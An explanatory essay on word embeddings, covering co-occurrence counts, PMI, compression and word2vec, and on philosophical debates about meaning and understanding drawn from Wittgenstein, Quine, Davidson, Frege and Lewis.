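# Word embeddings, meaning and understanding

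## What is a word embedding?

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that a computer program assigns to a word. The program computes the list from how people use the word in a large body of text, called a corpus. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Embeddings became widely used in language technology after 2013, and the large language models behind today's chatbots each contain a table of them.

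People disagree about whether such a list represents a word's meaning. Engineers say it does. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, a chapter of their standard textbook on language processing, define embeddings as "vector representations of the meaning of words". Critics answer that the list records only which words occur together, and Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, warns against assuming that language models capture meaning in the way people do. Both sides often treat three separate questions as one: what the noun "meaning" refers to, what makes a stored structure a representation of anything, and what a speaker must be able to do to understand a word.

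### Counting neighbours

The simplest embeddings need nothing beyond counting. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, give a toy example with invented counts, showing how often each of three words occurs near each of three others:

| Word | near "paws" | near "bark" | near "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |
| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |
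| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |

Each row is a vector. A real table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often between 10,000 and 50,000, and most of its cells hold zero. "Near" is usually defined as within a few words on either side, and the size of this window affects which words have similar vectors. Jurafsky and Martin report that with a window of two words on each side, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books, were other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale. With five words on each side, they were other words from the Harry Potter books, such as "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy".

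Three numbers fix a point in three-dimensional space, so a row is also an arrow from the origin to that point. Frequent words have longer arrows simply because they have higher counts. The standard measure of similarity therefore ignores length and compares directions. It is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}=\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

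A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means opposite directions. For "dog" and "cat" the top of the fraction is 50 × 48 + 77 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 2,714. The lengths of the arrows are about 91.9 and 48.2, so the cosine is about 0.61. The same calculation gives about 0.21 for "dog" and "bird" and about 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". These nine counts are enough to put the pairs in roughly the order a person would choose.

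The row for "dog" records that "dog" stood near "bark" 77 times. It contains no picture or definition of a dog. It does not record that dogs bark, since a sentence denying it would raise the count just as much. Similarly, "Dogs have no wings" would add to the last column if the program treated "wings" as a form of "wing". The column for "bark" combines the noise with the outside of a tree, because the program counts spellings. The table also ignores word order, so "the dog chased the bird" and "the bird chased the dog" add the same counts. A critic who says that the table records only which words occur together is correct at this stage. How much about meaning somebody can recover from such a record remains an open question.

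### Weighting and compressing the counts

A raw count mixes up how strongly two words go together with how common each of them is anyway. "The" occurs near almost everything, so a high count with "the" is worth little. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log_2\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

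Here $P(w,c)$ is the share of all counted pairs that join word $w$ to context word $c$, and $P(w)$ and $P(c)$ are the shares that contain $w$ and $c$ respectively. If the words were independent, the fraction would equal 1 and the PMI would be 0. Each additional point of PMI means that the pair is twice as frequent relative to chance.

The toy table holds 241 pairs. "Dog" appears in 130 of them and "bark" in 91, so they would appear together about 49 times by chance. They actually appear together 77 times, or 1.57 times as often, which gives a PMI of 0.65. "Cat" and "paws" have a higher PMI, 1.13, even though "dog" appears with "paws" more often than "cat" does. This is because "cat" is rarer than "dog" and would appear with "paws" only 22 times by chance, but does so 48 times.

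Counts from Wikipedia show the same correction on a larger scale. The appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook reports that "information" appears near "data" 3,982 times and "cherry" near "pie" only 442 times. Yet in a calculation restricted to four words and five contexts, the first pair has a PMI of 0.09 and the second a PMI of 4.38. Most practitioners also replace negative values with zero, which gives positive PMI (PPMI), because only an enormous corpus can show that two uncommon words occur together less often than chance predicts. PMI also tends to give very rare words very high scores, and a common remedy is to raise the context counts to the power 0.75 before computing their probabilities.

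A row of 50,000 numbers is unwieldy, whether or not they are weighted. It also treats "car" and "automobile" as unrelated columns, so a word that often occurs near "car" gains no similarity to one that often occurs near "automobile". Compression deals with both problems. The classic technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites the table with new columns, each a weighted mixture of the old ones, and ranks them by how much of the table's variation they account for. The analyst keeps the first few hundred columns, which no longer correspond to particular words, and drops the rest. Latent semantic analysis, an influential model from the 1990s, works this way.

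Even the toy table shows how much these choices matter:

| Treatment of the toy table | dog–cat | dog–bird | cat–bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| PPMI | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Raw counts, compressed to two columns | 0.96 | 0.23 | −0.06 |

PPMI leaves each animal with a single column above zero, a different one for each, so no two animals have any similarity. Compressing the table to two columns keeps about 90 per cent of its variation (the sum of its squared entries), but most of what is lost is the contrast between "paws" and "bark", which was the main thing separating "dog" from "cat". Having only three columns exaggerates the effect, but in real tables too, a similarity score depends on both the text and how it is processed.

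### Predicting instead of counting

Since 2013 many researchers have trained small neural networks to predict words instead of counting them. The best-known program that does this is word2vec, from a team at Google. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two versions of the prediction task. In the continuous bag of words version, the network predicts a missing word from its neighbours (four on each side worked best). In the skip-gram version, it predicts the neighbours from the word.

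Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, works through the arithmetic. Take a vocabulary of 10,000 words and vectors of 300 numbers. Training for the missing-word task then goes like this:

1. The program fills two tables with random numbers. The input table has a row of 300 numbers for every word, and the output table has a column of 300 numbers for every word.
2. The program picks a place in the corpus and hides the word that stands there. It turns each neighbour into a list of 10,000 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 at that word's position. Multiplying this list by the input table just copies out the neighbour's row. The average of the copied rows is the hidden layer, $h$.
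3. For every word $j$ in the vocabulary, the program computes a score $u_j$, the dot product of $h$ with that word's output column $v'_j$ (multiply the matching entries, then add up the results).
4. A function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: $y_j = \exp(u_j)/\sum_k \exp(u_k)$.
5. The program compares the probabilities with the word that really stood there. The error is $e_j = y_j - 1$ for that word and $e_j = y_j$ for all the others. The program then subtracts $\eta\, e_j h$ from each output column, where $\eta$ is a small number, the learning rate. It also subtracts $\eta \sum_j e_j v'_j$, divided by the number of neighbours, from each neighbour's input row.

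Suppose the hidden word is "dog" and the network has given it a probability of 0.2, with 0.1 for "cat". The errors are −0.8 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat". At a learning rate of 0.025, the starting value Mikolov and colleagues used, the program adds 0.02 times $h$ to the output column for "dog" and subtracts 0.0025 times $h$ from the column for "cat". Each change is tiny, but the program makes such changes throughout a corpus that may contain billions of words.

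After training, the engineer usually discards the predictions and keeps the input table. The table's rows are the word vectors, made up of the weights leading into the hidden layer. As Jurafsky and Martin write, "We don't actually care about this prediction task".

The skip-gram version shows most clearly why this procedure gives similar words similar vectors. Whenever "paws" appears near "dog" or "cat", training pulls that word's row towards the output column for "paws". The rows for "dog" and "cat" become similar because the same columns pull on both, even if the two words never appear in the same sentence. *The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) uses an old distinction from linguistics. Words that occur together, such as "dog" and "bark", have a syntagmatic relation, while words that could replace each other, such as "hungry" and "thirsty" in "the wolf is hungry", have a paradigmatic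 one. Models that compare words by their shared neighbours pick up paradigmatic relations.

The procedure as described is slow, because each step adjusts the output column of every word in the vocabulary. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced a cheaper substitute, negative sampling. The network now only has to tell real neighbours from random words. Given "apricot jam" in the corpus, the program takes "apricot" and "jam" as a real pair and draws a few fake partners for "apricot", say "aardvark". The probability that a pair with vectors $w$ and $c$ is real is

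$$P(+\mid w,c)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-c\cdot w)}$$

and training raises it for the real pair and lowers it for the fakes.

Word2vec never builds a table of counts, but Jurafsky and Martin report a 2014 result by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg that it implicitly optimises a function of a count table with PPMI weighting. So prediction gives the network no additional source of information about dogs. It compresses the same facts about which words occur near each other into a few hundred numbers, and it has some of the same gaps. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues themselves point out that word vectors do not represent word order, and that the vectors for "Canada" and "Air" cannot easily be combined to represent the airline.

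Arseniev-Koehler (2021) observes in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* that a word vector is arbitrary and uninformative outside its own space. Rotating the whole space changes every number in the vectors but leaves every cosine between them the same. Any information the vectors hold about words is therefore in their positions relative to one another.

### Static and contextual embeddings

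Word2vec produces static embeddings, which means that each word has one fixed vector. The vector for "mouse" therefore blends the word's uses for the rodent and the computer device. A contextual embedding is a vector that a language model computes for one occurrence of a word in a text, so "mouse" has different vectors in "the mouse ran" and "the mouse needs a battery".

Current systems use both static and contextual embeddings. A large language model stores one static vector for every word or word part in its vocabulary. When it processes a text, it first looks up these vectors, and its later layers turn them into contextual ones by repeatedly mixing in information from the surrounding text. The contextual vectors exist only while the model is processing that text. Static embeddings are also used outside language models. Arseniev-Koehler describes how social scientists train them on books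 and newspapers from different decades to trace changes in stereotypes. The August 2026 release of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, still has a chapter on embeddings before the one on the transformer, the design behind large language models.

Grindrod and colleagues think the dispute about co-occurrence still applies to models that use contextual vectors. In their view, these models remain distributional at the core because they still start from a vector that captures a word's distribution across a corpus. They make an exception for the further training that chatbots receive, often from human feedback, which departs from the purely distributional approach.

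### Harris and Firth

All these methods assume the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Engineers usually credit it to two linguists of the 1950s, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth. In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette (2022) reread both linguists' work and found that their theories differ a good deal from each other, and that Firth's also differs from the way engineers use it.

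Harris wanted to base linguistics only on observable patterns. He wrote that an analysis of how the elements of a language combine should be complete "without intrusion of other features such as history or meaning". But he also thought distribution could help explain meaning. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" can occur in nearly all the same surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some, and he held that in general "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". He knew the correlation was imperfect. For example, "bumped into a pole" can describe a minor accident or meeting someone from Poland. Sahlgren notes that commentators still disagree about the role of meaning in Harris's method. In one passage Harris treats distribution as a correlate of meaning, while in another he says the meanings a linguistic structure carries "can only be due to" relations among its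 elements.

Firth supplied the slogan "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". He was talking about collocation, the habitual pairing of words, which he considered one "mode of meaning" among several. He thought a full account also had to cover the "context of situation", which included the people taking part, what they do, the objects around them and the effects of their words. His student T. F. Mitchell carried out such a study on the language of buying and selling in Libyan markets. Firth even recommended putting pictures next to definitions and lists of collocations. Word embeddings are learned only from text, so they fit his view of meaning poorly. Brunila and LaViolette conclude that embeddings are closer in spirit to Harris's work, even though researchers quote Firth. The link to both men was also partly made in hindsight, since most of the papers that developed word vectors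 in the 1990s cited neither.

### Three readings of the distributional hypothesis

The claim that similar meanings go with similar contexts does not explain why they do. Arseniev-Koehler distinguishes a weak, a middle and a strong answer, and the meaning of "embeddings represent meaning" depends on which answer is used.

On the weak reading, distribution is evidence of meaning. Lenci (2008), in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research*, describes meaning on this view as a "latent variable", an unobserved cause of the patterns in the text. "Dog" appears near "bark" because of what the two words mean (and because dogs bark), and the analyst infers the meaning from the pattern. The meaning of "dog" could be almost anything, such as an idea in the head, a rule for using the word, or a relation between the word and the animals. An embedding then represents meaning in the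 sense that it carries usable information about meaning, much as tree rings carry information about past rainfall. A critic can accept all of this and still hold that the vector contains no meaning.

The middle reading is a psychological claim, which experiments can count against. It holds that people learn part of what they know about a word from the words that appear around it. Lenci doubts that anyone learns "dog" or "walk" without some experience of dogs and walking, but he thinks that we most probably learn words like "society" and "idea" by seeing how others use them. On this reading, an embedding models part of what a speaker learns about a word, and that part is larger for some words than for others.

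On the strong reading, a word's distribution makes up its meaning and is not just evidence of it. The vector is then a measurement of the meaning itself, imperfect only because the corpus is finite and compression loses information. Sahlgren comes close to this position, arguing that under the assumptions of the distributional approach its vectors are "full-blown accounts of linguistic meaning". His argument depends heavily on those assumptions. He follows Harris in counting as linguistic only what is internal to language, which excludes the relation between "dog" and dogs from the start. Philosophers who hold that a theory of meaning must specify how the world has to be for a sentence to be true will reject that restriction. Lenci quotes David Lewis: "Semantics with no treatment of truth-conditions is not semantics".

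The middle reading is easy to confuse with the strong one, but does not imply it. Lenci himself uses the label "strong" for a view about how minds form their representations of words, which is a claim about causes. That claim could be true even if the claim about what meaning consists in is false. A child may learn "society" almost entirely from other people's sentences, but it does not follow that the meaning of "society" is a pattern in those sentences.

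The success of embeddings cannot show which reading is right, because all three predict that words with similar meanings will get similar vectors. They differ on whether the meaning of "dog" explains the contexts it appears in, or those contexts explain its meaning. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge that a full defence of a distributional theory would have to answer this question, but they set it aside. Textbooks tend to blur it. Jurafsky and Martin write that words in similar contexts "tend to have similar meanings", which is the weak reading. A few pages later they credit the linguists of the 1950s with proposing to define a word's meaning by its distribution, which is the strong one. An engineer who means the weak reading and a critic who is attacking the strong one do not yet disagree.

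## What does the noun "meaning" name?

Saying that a vector represents the meaning of "dog" treats "the meaning of 'dog'" as a phrase that refers to something, as "the owner of the dog" does. This raises the questions of what sort of thing it refers to, and whether a list of 300 numbers could be that thing or represent it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning*, most philosophers of language now think that meanings are entities, but they disagree about what kind. Several of the best-known philosophers of the twentieth century thought it was a mistake to treat meanings as entities at all.

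### Ordinary speech

English speakers often use "meaning" and "mean" without referring to a thing, even when the grammar suggests one. Someone who asks for the meaning of "oculist" is usually given another word, "eye-doctor", rather than an object. "The word has a meaning" has the same grammar as "the dog has a collar", but it is only another way of saying that the word is meaningful. Similarly, "he grasps the meaning" sounds like "he grasps the rope", but it amounts to "he understands the word". "She means it" usually describes a speaker's sincerity rather than the meaning of a word, as when a woman says "I should be delighted to see you" and means it.

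These paraphrases show that the grammar of the noun "meaning" is poor evidence that meanings are things, so anyone who believes they are needs some further reason. The paraphrases do not prove that there are no meanings, though. "The dog has an owner" can be paraphrased as "somebody owns the dog", but the owner still exists.

### Nouns and dead signs

The classic warning about this comes from Wittgenstein's *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933–34. It opens with the question "What is the meaning of a word?" He says that questions like this one, or "What is length?", give us a "mental cramp" because we feel that we ought to point to something and cannot. In the transcript's wording (the published edition differs), "we try to find a substance for a substantive", meaning a noun. His remedy is to ask how people explain the meaning of a word, much as one might approach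 length by asking how people measure it. The meaning is whatever the explanation explains. People explain "dog" with other words or by pointing at dogs, and neither produces a third item alongside the word and the animal.

Wittgenstein thinks the search for a third item seems so natural partly because we habitually treat every word as a proper name and then confuse the bearer of the name with the name's meaning. Another reason is that written signs seem dead on their own. The logician Gottlob Frege had ridiculed the idea that mathematics is about marks on paper. We are then tempted to conclude that something must be added to the marks to bring them to life, perhaps a mental image or a thought.

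Wittgenstein tests this idea by replacing the mental image that supposedly gives life to the word "red" with a piece of red paper, like a sample on a chart of colour names. The paper does everything the image did, and more vividly, yet nobody thinks that a patch of paint brings a dead written word to life. The image seemed able to do so only because it was hidden. He concludes that anything accompanying the sign "would for us just be another sign", and that if anything is the life of the sign, it is the sign's use.

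By "use" he means the things people do in response to words as well as the way they put words together. In one of his examples, a shopkeeper receives a slip of paper with the words "six apples". The shopkeeper compares "apple" with the labels on his shelves, counts up to six, and takes an apple for each number.

He makes a related point with arrows. An arrow can serve as an order to walk in a certain direction, but somebody could read it as an order to walk the opposite way. Adding a second arrow to explain the first does not help, because the second can be read in the same two ways. However many arrows one adds, nothing interprets the last one.

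### Is a vector just another sign?

If the written word "dog" is dead by itself, putting its 300 numbers beside it does not give it meaning. The numbers help less than the red paper, which at least has the colour in question. They are also as open to interpretation as an arrow. Rotating the whole space preserves every cosine, so an engineer could move "teapot" to exactly where "dog" was, provided the two vectors are equally long. Somebody who found the list of numbers on a scrap of paper could not tell which word it belonged to, let alone what the word meant.

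So Wittgenstein's argument succeeds against the claim that the vector is something extra that makes the word meaningful, but it may not succeed against every defence of vectors.

A defender might reply that a vector summarises a word's use rather than merely accompanying the word, and that use was supposed to be what mattered. This is partly right, since the numbers come from what people have written. But a summary of how people use a word is not itself a use of the word, any more than a shop's ledger is a purchase. The summary also omits much of that use. A corpus records which words appeared near "apples", but not the shopkeeper taking six of them off the shelf, unless somebody wrote that down.

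A better reply is that a language model calculates with the vector, and the numbers affect which word comes out next. Nobody reads or interprets the vector along the way, so Wittgenstein's argument does not apply to this use. He allowed that psychologists might construct a "mind-model" to explain what people do, and thought that the problems it raised would belong to natural science. One can treat a vector in the same way. It may help to explain why a program produces "dog" where a person would, without being the meaning of "dog". The *Blue Book* argument does not settle whether a vector used this way represents anything.

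### Having a meaning and sharing one

Quine (1948), in *On What There Is*, argues that a word like "dog" can be meaningful even if there is no such thing as its meaning. His invented opponent, McX, believes in abstract things such as redness. McX argues that since even Quine admits that "is red" has a meaning, there is at least one abstract thing, namely that meaning. Quine responds by "refusing to admit meanings", and adds that he is not thereby denying that words are meaningful. He and McX could agree on which expressions are meaningful and differ only about whether being meaningful consists in possessing an object.

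On his view, the only useful things people say about meanings are that an expression has one, which he called significance, and that two expressions have the same one, which is synonymy. To "give the meaning" of an expression is just to utter a synonym, usually a clearer one. He hoped to explain both significance and synonymy by what people do when they hear or utter the expressions, and admitted that this would be hard.

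We can lay two sticks side by side and see that they have the same length without finding a third object, the length, that they share. Sameness of meaning might likewise be a relation between words that involves no third object, the meaning.

A table of vectors could show which words are alike in meaning without being a table of meanings. Engineers mostly use such tables to compare words. If we compute the cosine for every pair of words in a vocabulary of 10,000, record the 49,995,000 results, and delete the vectors, we can still look up how similar any two words are by cosine. But each number in the new table belongs to a pair of words, and none belongs to "dog" alone. A mileage chart similarly gives the distances between towns without giving any town's position on the globe.

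A high cosine between two words does not make them synonyms in the strict sense. If one word means the same as a second, and the second means the same as a third, then the first and third must mean the same too. High cosines don't guarantee this. Suppose an engineer counts two words as synonyms when their cosine is at least 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees or less. Two words could each be 25.8 degrees from a third, on opposite sides of it, and so each count as its synonym. The angle between them would be nearly 52 degrees and their cosine only about 0.62, so they would not count as synonyms of each other. Cosines measure degrees of likeness, and somebody has to decide how much likeness is enough.

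Vectors help even less with significance. Word2vec gives every word in its vocabulary a row of random numbers before training begins, so having a vector cannot be what makes a word meaningful. A misspelling that occurs often enough also gets a row.

Lepore and Ludwig (2006), in *Ontology in the Theory of Meaning*, describe Quine as a complete nihilist about both meanings as entities and the notion of synonymy. Someone who agrees with him has to describe vectors as measuring similarity of use, without assuming that there is a further fact about sameness of meaning for the measurements to match.

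### Do meanings do any work?

Davidson (1967), in *Truth and meaning*, made the more practical complaint that meanings do not seem to "oil the wheels of a theory of meaning". He wanted a theory that would show how people who know a limited number of words can understand an unlimited number of sentences. Assigning a thing to each word as its meaning, then explaining how the things combine, did not seem to him to help, though it looks like the obvious way to build such a theory.

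His example, which Ludwig (2011) works through in *Donald Davidson*, is the sentence "Theaetetus flies". If we assign the man Theaetetus to the name and the property of flying to the verb, we have a list of two items, but the sentence is not a list, because it is true or false. Adding the relation between a thing and a property that it has only gives us a list of three items. We need a rule for putting the items together, and no further item will serve as one.

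Once we have a rule, some of the items turn out to be unnecessary. Sider, in *Davidson*, a handout on these arguments, sets out Davidson's case of "Annette", "the father of Annette", "the father of the father of Annette" and so on. Two clauses deal with the whole series:

1. "Annette" refers to Annette.
2. "The father of", followed by another of these terms, refers to the father of the person to whom that term refers.

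The clauses cover infinitely many phrases, and they assign nothing at all to the words "the father of".

Vectors have the same problem. A vector for "Theaetetus" and a vector for "flies" are just a list of two vectors. We could add them, but the order of addition doesn't affect the sum, so "Theaetetus teaches Socrates" and "Socrates teaches Theaetetus" would get the same result. A more elaborate rule could distinguish the two sentences, but it would still produce another vector, which wouldn't tell a person what the sentence means.

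Lepore and Ludwig sharpen the complaint with an example. They construct a theory that assigns a meaning to every expression of a small language and delivers results such as "'Caesar is ambitious' means *Caesar is ambitious*". The theory seems to work until they give the meaning of "is ambitious" a name of its own, "Brutus". The result is then that "Caesar is ambitious" means the value of Brutus given Caesar as argument. This doesn't help anyone understand the sentence, even though the theory still pairs each expression with the same entity. The original version was informative only because its readers understood the English words on the right-hand side and could take them as a translation of the words on the left, not because it assigned meanings to expressions.

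The same trick can be done with vectors. A theory could say that the French phrase "est ambitieux" means vector number 4,817, and print the vector in full. A student could memorise such a table for the whole of French and not understand a sentence of it. In practice, engineers inspect an embedding by printing the word's nearest neighbours, such as "Sunnydale" for "Hogwarts". The results are often striking, but only to someone who already knows what Sunnydale is, so this method also relies on the reader's understanding of other words.

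Lepore and Ludwig want a theory that would enable anyone who knew it to understand the sentences of a language. An engineer may not be aiming for that, in which case the objection matters less. The name "Brutus" may also be uninformative only because it is a label. The phrase "the number in the sealed envelope" doesn't tell anyone the number, though the envelope contains one. Likewise, "Brutus" may name a real meaning, and a fuller description of it would be informative. This defence seems fair for meanings in general, but it doesn't work for vectors, because nobody can work out from a vector when "César est ambitieux" would be true, even with all 300 numbers visible.

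Davidson proposed dropping meanings and using a theory of truth instead. From clauses about individual words, such a theory derives a statement for each sentence, for example that "Jean dort" is true if and only if John is sleeping. The best-known objection is that statements of this form can be true but misleading. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white and 2 + 2 = 4, but someone who took that to be the sentence's meaning would have misunderstood it. Ludwig answers that the person must know the theory and also know that its clauses use words that translate the words they are about.

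At the end of his handout, Sider raises a different problem, with words like "necessarily". "Ted is a philosopher" and "2 + 2 = 4" are both true, but "Necessarily, Ted is a philosopher" is false, while "Necessarily, 2 + 2 = 4" is true. So a sentence must contribute more than its truth or falsity to a longer sentence that contains it. Sider suspects that "necessarily" may have to operate on a meaning after all.

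### Frege's sense and reference

Frege had found a similar need for something richer in the case of names. "The Evening Star" and "the Morning Star" both name the planet Venus. If the meaning of each phrase were simply the object it names, they would have the same meaning, and anyone who understood both would know without looking at the sky that they name one thing. In fact somebody had to discover it by observation. Frege's explanation was that the two phrases have the same reference but differ in what he called sense. (Quine uses the same example. He agrees that it separates meaning from naming, but does not accept that there are senses.)

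The problem also arises for words other than names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from Quine about "cordate", a creature with a heart, and "renate", a creature with a kidney. Suppose that the two words apply to exactly the same animals. "All cordates are cordates" is trivial, while "All cordates are renates" states a biological fact, and John might believe the first and have no opinion about the second. A theory that mentions only what the words apply to cannot explain how "John believes that all cordates are cordates" could be true and "John believes that all cordates are renates" false.

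Word vectors can distinguish words more finely than reference does. "Cordate" (having a heart) and "renate" (having kidneys) apply to the same animals, but in any large collection of biology texts "cordate" would tend to occur near words about hearts and "renate" near words about kidneys, so training would give them different vectors.

But Frege also required the sense of an expression to determine its reference, so that two expressions with the same sense cannot refer to different things. Nothing in the way a program computes a vector guarantees this. Words with the same sense can also have different vectors. If doctors write "oculist" and patients write "eye-doctor", the two words will appear near somewhat different words and therefore have different vectors, though a dictionary would rightly define one by the other.

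### Lewis's job description

Frege's followers still had to explain what senses are. Lewis (1970), in *General Semantics*, suggests that to find out, we should "ask what a meaning does, and then find something that does that", rather than study the noun itself.

According to Lewis, the meaning of a sentence determines whether it is true in various possible situations. The meaning of a name determines which thing, if any, it names in those situations, and the meaning of a common noun such as "dog" determines which things it applies to. Lewis calls the result the expression's extension, which is a truth value (true or false) for a sentence, a thing for a name, and a set of things for a common noun. The extension usually depends on the facts as well as on the meaning. It can also depend on who is speaking, when and where, as with "I am Porky" or "Today is Tuesday". Lewis combines all these factors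 into an index, which contains a possible world, a time, a place, a speaker, an audience, and a few other items.

Something that determines how one thing depends on others is, in mathematics, a function. So a function from indices to extensions does at least part of what a meaning does, and Lewis calls it an intension. The intension of "dog" takes an index $i$ and returns a set:

$$\phi_{\text{dog}}(i)=\{x : x \text{ is a dog at the world and time of } i\}$$

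Functions also take care of combination. The intension of the verb "grunts" takes the intension of a name and returns the intension of a sentence. Applied to the name "Porky", it gives

$$\phi_{\text{grunts}}(\phi_{\text{Porky}})(i)=\text{true}\quad\text{if and only if}\quad \phi_{\text{Porky}}(i)\text{ grunts at the world and time of } i$$

Lewis replies that the formula is not circular, even though it uses the word "grunts" to give the meaning of "grunts", because he is describing the function in English and the function itself is not made of English words. Adjectives take noun intensions and return noun intensions. The word "alleged" shows why they cannot simply work on sets. Even if the Communists and the Maoists somewhere were exactly the same people, the alleged Communists and the alleged Maoists might not be. Intensions also handle "necessarily", since a sentence is necessarily true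 when its intension gives the value true at every possible world, with the rest of the index held fixed.

Lewis identifies the meaning of a compound expression with a tree that records its parts and the intension of each part. The expression's intension alone is not enough, because "Snow is white or it isn't" and "Grass is green or it isn't" are both true at every index, and so have the same intension, but clearly differ in meaning. Their trees differ because "snow is white" and "grass is green" have different intensions. For single words, he accepts sameness of intension as enough for synonymy. He admits that the trees may divide meanings too finely, since a double negation can never have the same meaning as the plain sentence, and that some of his choices are arbitrary. A reader troubled by this may say that real meanings are something else and that his constructions "do duty" for them,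 because the two correspond one to one.

If, as that concession allows, a set-theoretic construction can stand in for a meaning by doing what a meaning does, then being only a list of numbers doesn't disqualify a vector. An objector has to argue that the vector doesn't do what a meaning does. The table takes the jobs Lewis gives to meanings one at a time.

| Job of a meaning | What does it for Lewis | Could a vector do it? |
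|---|---|---|
| Settle, together with the facts, whether a sentence is true | An intension | Not by itself; it needs a rule connecting vectors with things |
| Combine with other meanings into the meaning of a sentence | Functions that take intensions and return intensions | Yes in form, given suitable functions on vectors, but the result may lack truth conditions |
| Account for synonymy | Sameness of intension, or of the whole tree for compound expressions | Roughly, as a degree of similarity |

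The intension of "dog" takes a complete possible world and a time and returns the dogs, whereas a vector picks out nothing in that world without an added rule. For example, a program could also turn photographs into vectors and answer "dog" whenever a photograph's vector had a high enough cosine with the word's. Together, the vector and the rule would do a little of what an intension does, but with a different rule the same vector could pick out cats. Lewis rejected theories that merely translate words into other symbols on similar grounds, because they leave out truth conditions.

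Combination is more promising than Davidson's complaint suggests. Lewis points out that his scheme of functions and arguments does not depend on what the meanings of names and sentences are. They could even be "ideas in someone's mind", so they could be vectors. "Porky" would have a vector, and "grunts" would have a function that turns a name's vector into a sentence's vector. An ordinary embedding table gives both words the same kind of list, so an engineer would have to add the functions. We still couldn't work out from the sentence's vector when the sentence was true unless something connected the vector with the facts.

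### Two topics

Lewis's functions also invite a complaint from the opposite direction, that they leave out the people who speak the language. Lewis did this on purpose, because he thinks "only confusion comes of mixing" two topics. The first is the description of possible languages as abstract systems that link symbols with aspects of the world. The second is the description of the psychological and social facts that make one of these systems the language of a particular population.

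The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an anthropologist who studies the table manners of a distant tribe. She might describe which actions at the table count as polite and which as rude. Or she might ask what about the tribe's members makes these rules, rather than others, the ones that govern them. A complete answer to either question could leave the other unanswered.

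Suppose that from tomorrow all English speakers used "dog" for cats and "cat" for dogs. They would switch from an abstract system in which "dog" applies to dogs to one in which it applies to cats. Both systems existed all along, and neither would change. A program trained only on text written after the switch would give "dog" roughly the position among the other words that "cat" has now. The vectors would change too because the program computes them from what people write, which is among the facts that determine which system is their language.

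Part of the disagreement between Wittgenstein and the believers in meanings therefore looks less direct than it did at first. Someone can hold that "dog" owes its meaning entirely to how people use it, and also that this meaning is an intension. That person would expect vectors to be informative about meaning, since they record some of the use, but would not identify them with the intension. The strong reading of the distributional hypothesis rules out this combination, because it identifies the meaning of "dog" with a measurement of how a population writes, whereas Lewis identifies it with a function from possible worlds to sets of dogs. Defenders of the strong reading then have to explain how the measurement determines which animals the word applies to, or deny that a meaning has to determine that.

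## What does understanding a word require?

A dictionary contains the meaning of "oculist", in the sense that a reader can find it there, but it does not understand the word. So storing a meaning is different from understanding a word, whatever meanings turn out to be. Even if Lewis was right that the meaning of "dog" is a function from possible situations to sets of dogs, and an engineer somehow wrote that function into a computer's memory, it would still be an open question whether the computer understood "dog".

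Understanding a word is what enables a competent speaker to use it and respond to it correctly. Some philosophers think this is knowledge, and others think it is an ability. A third group holds that the word "understanding" covers several things, and that a speaker can have some of them without the others.

### The man with the colour chart

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein imagines giving a man the order "fetch me a red flower from that meadow", and asks how the man can know what sort of flower to bring, given only a word. The man might carry a chart with the names of colours in one column and coloured squares in another. He would run his finger from "red" to the square beside it, then look for a flower of the same colour.

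The chart pairs "red" with a red square, which is the information the man needs, but he still has to use it. He has to recognise the word he heard as the one on the chart, read along the row, compare the square with the flowers, and take the words as an order to bring one. He also has to take the square as a sample of a colour. If he thought "red" meant square, he would come back with nothing. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, a teacher points to a pencil and says "this is tove". A learner could similarly misunderstand, taking "tove" to mean a pencil, or round, or wood, or one, or hard.

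Adding written instructions to the colour chart doesn't settle how to read it, because the instructions can be misread too. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) considers a table that comes with a diagram of arrows showing how to read it. Normally the arrows run straight across, from each word to the picture beside it, but they could also slant, so that each word goes with a picture in another row. If red is just above green on the colour chart, a man who always reads one row down will bring a green flower when we ask for a red one. We could give him a second chart with straight arrows to explain the first, but he might take the arrows to show where to start before moving down a row. A third chart could also be misread, since "any interpretation still hangs in the air along with what it interprets". The same problem arises with arrows that tell someone which way to walk.

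People can read charts, so reading one cannot always require a further interpretation. Wittgenstein concludes that there is "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that people show this grasp in what they do. Teachers train children to run a finger straight across the chart, and after a while the children simply do it. A walker follows a signpost because he has learned to react to signposts in a certain way, and because there is a custom of using them.

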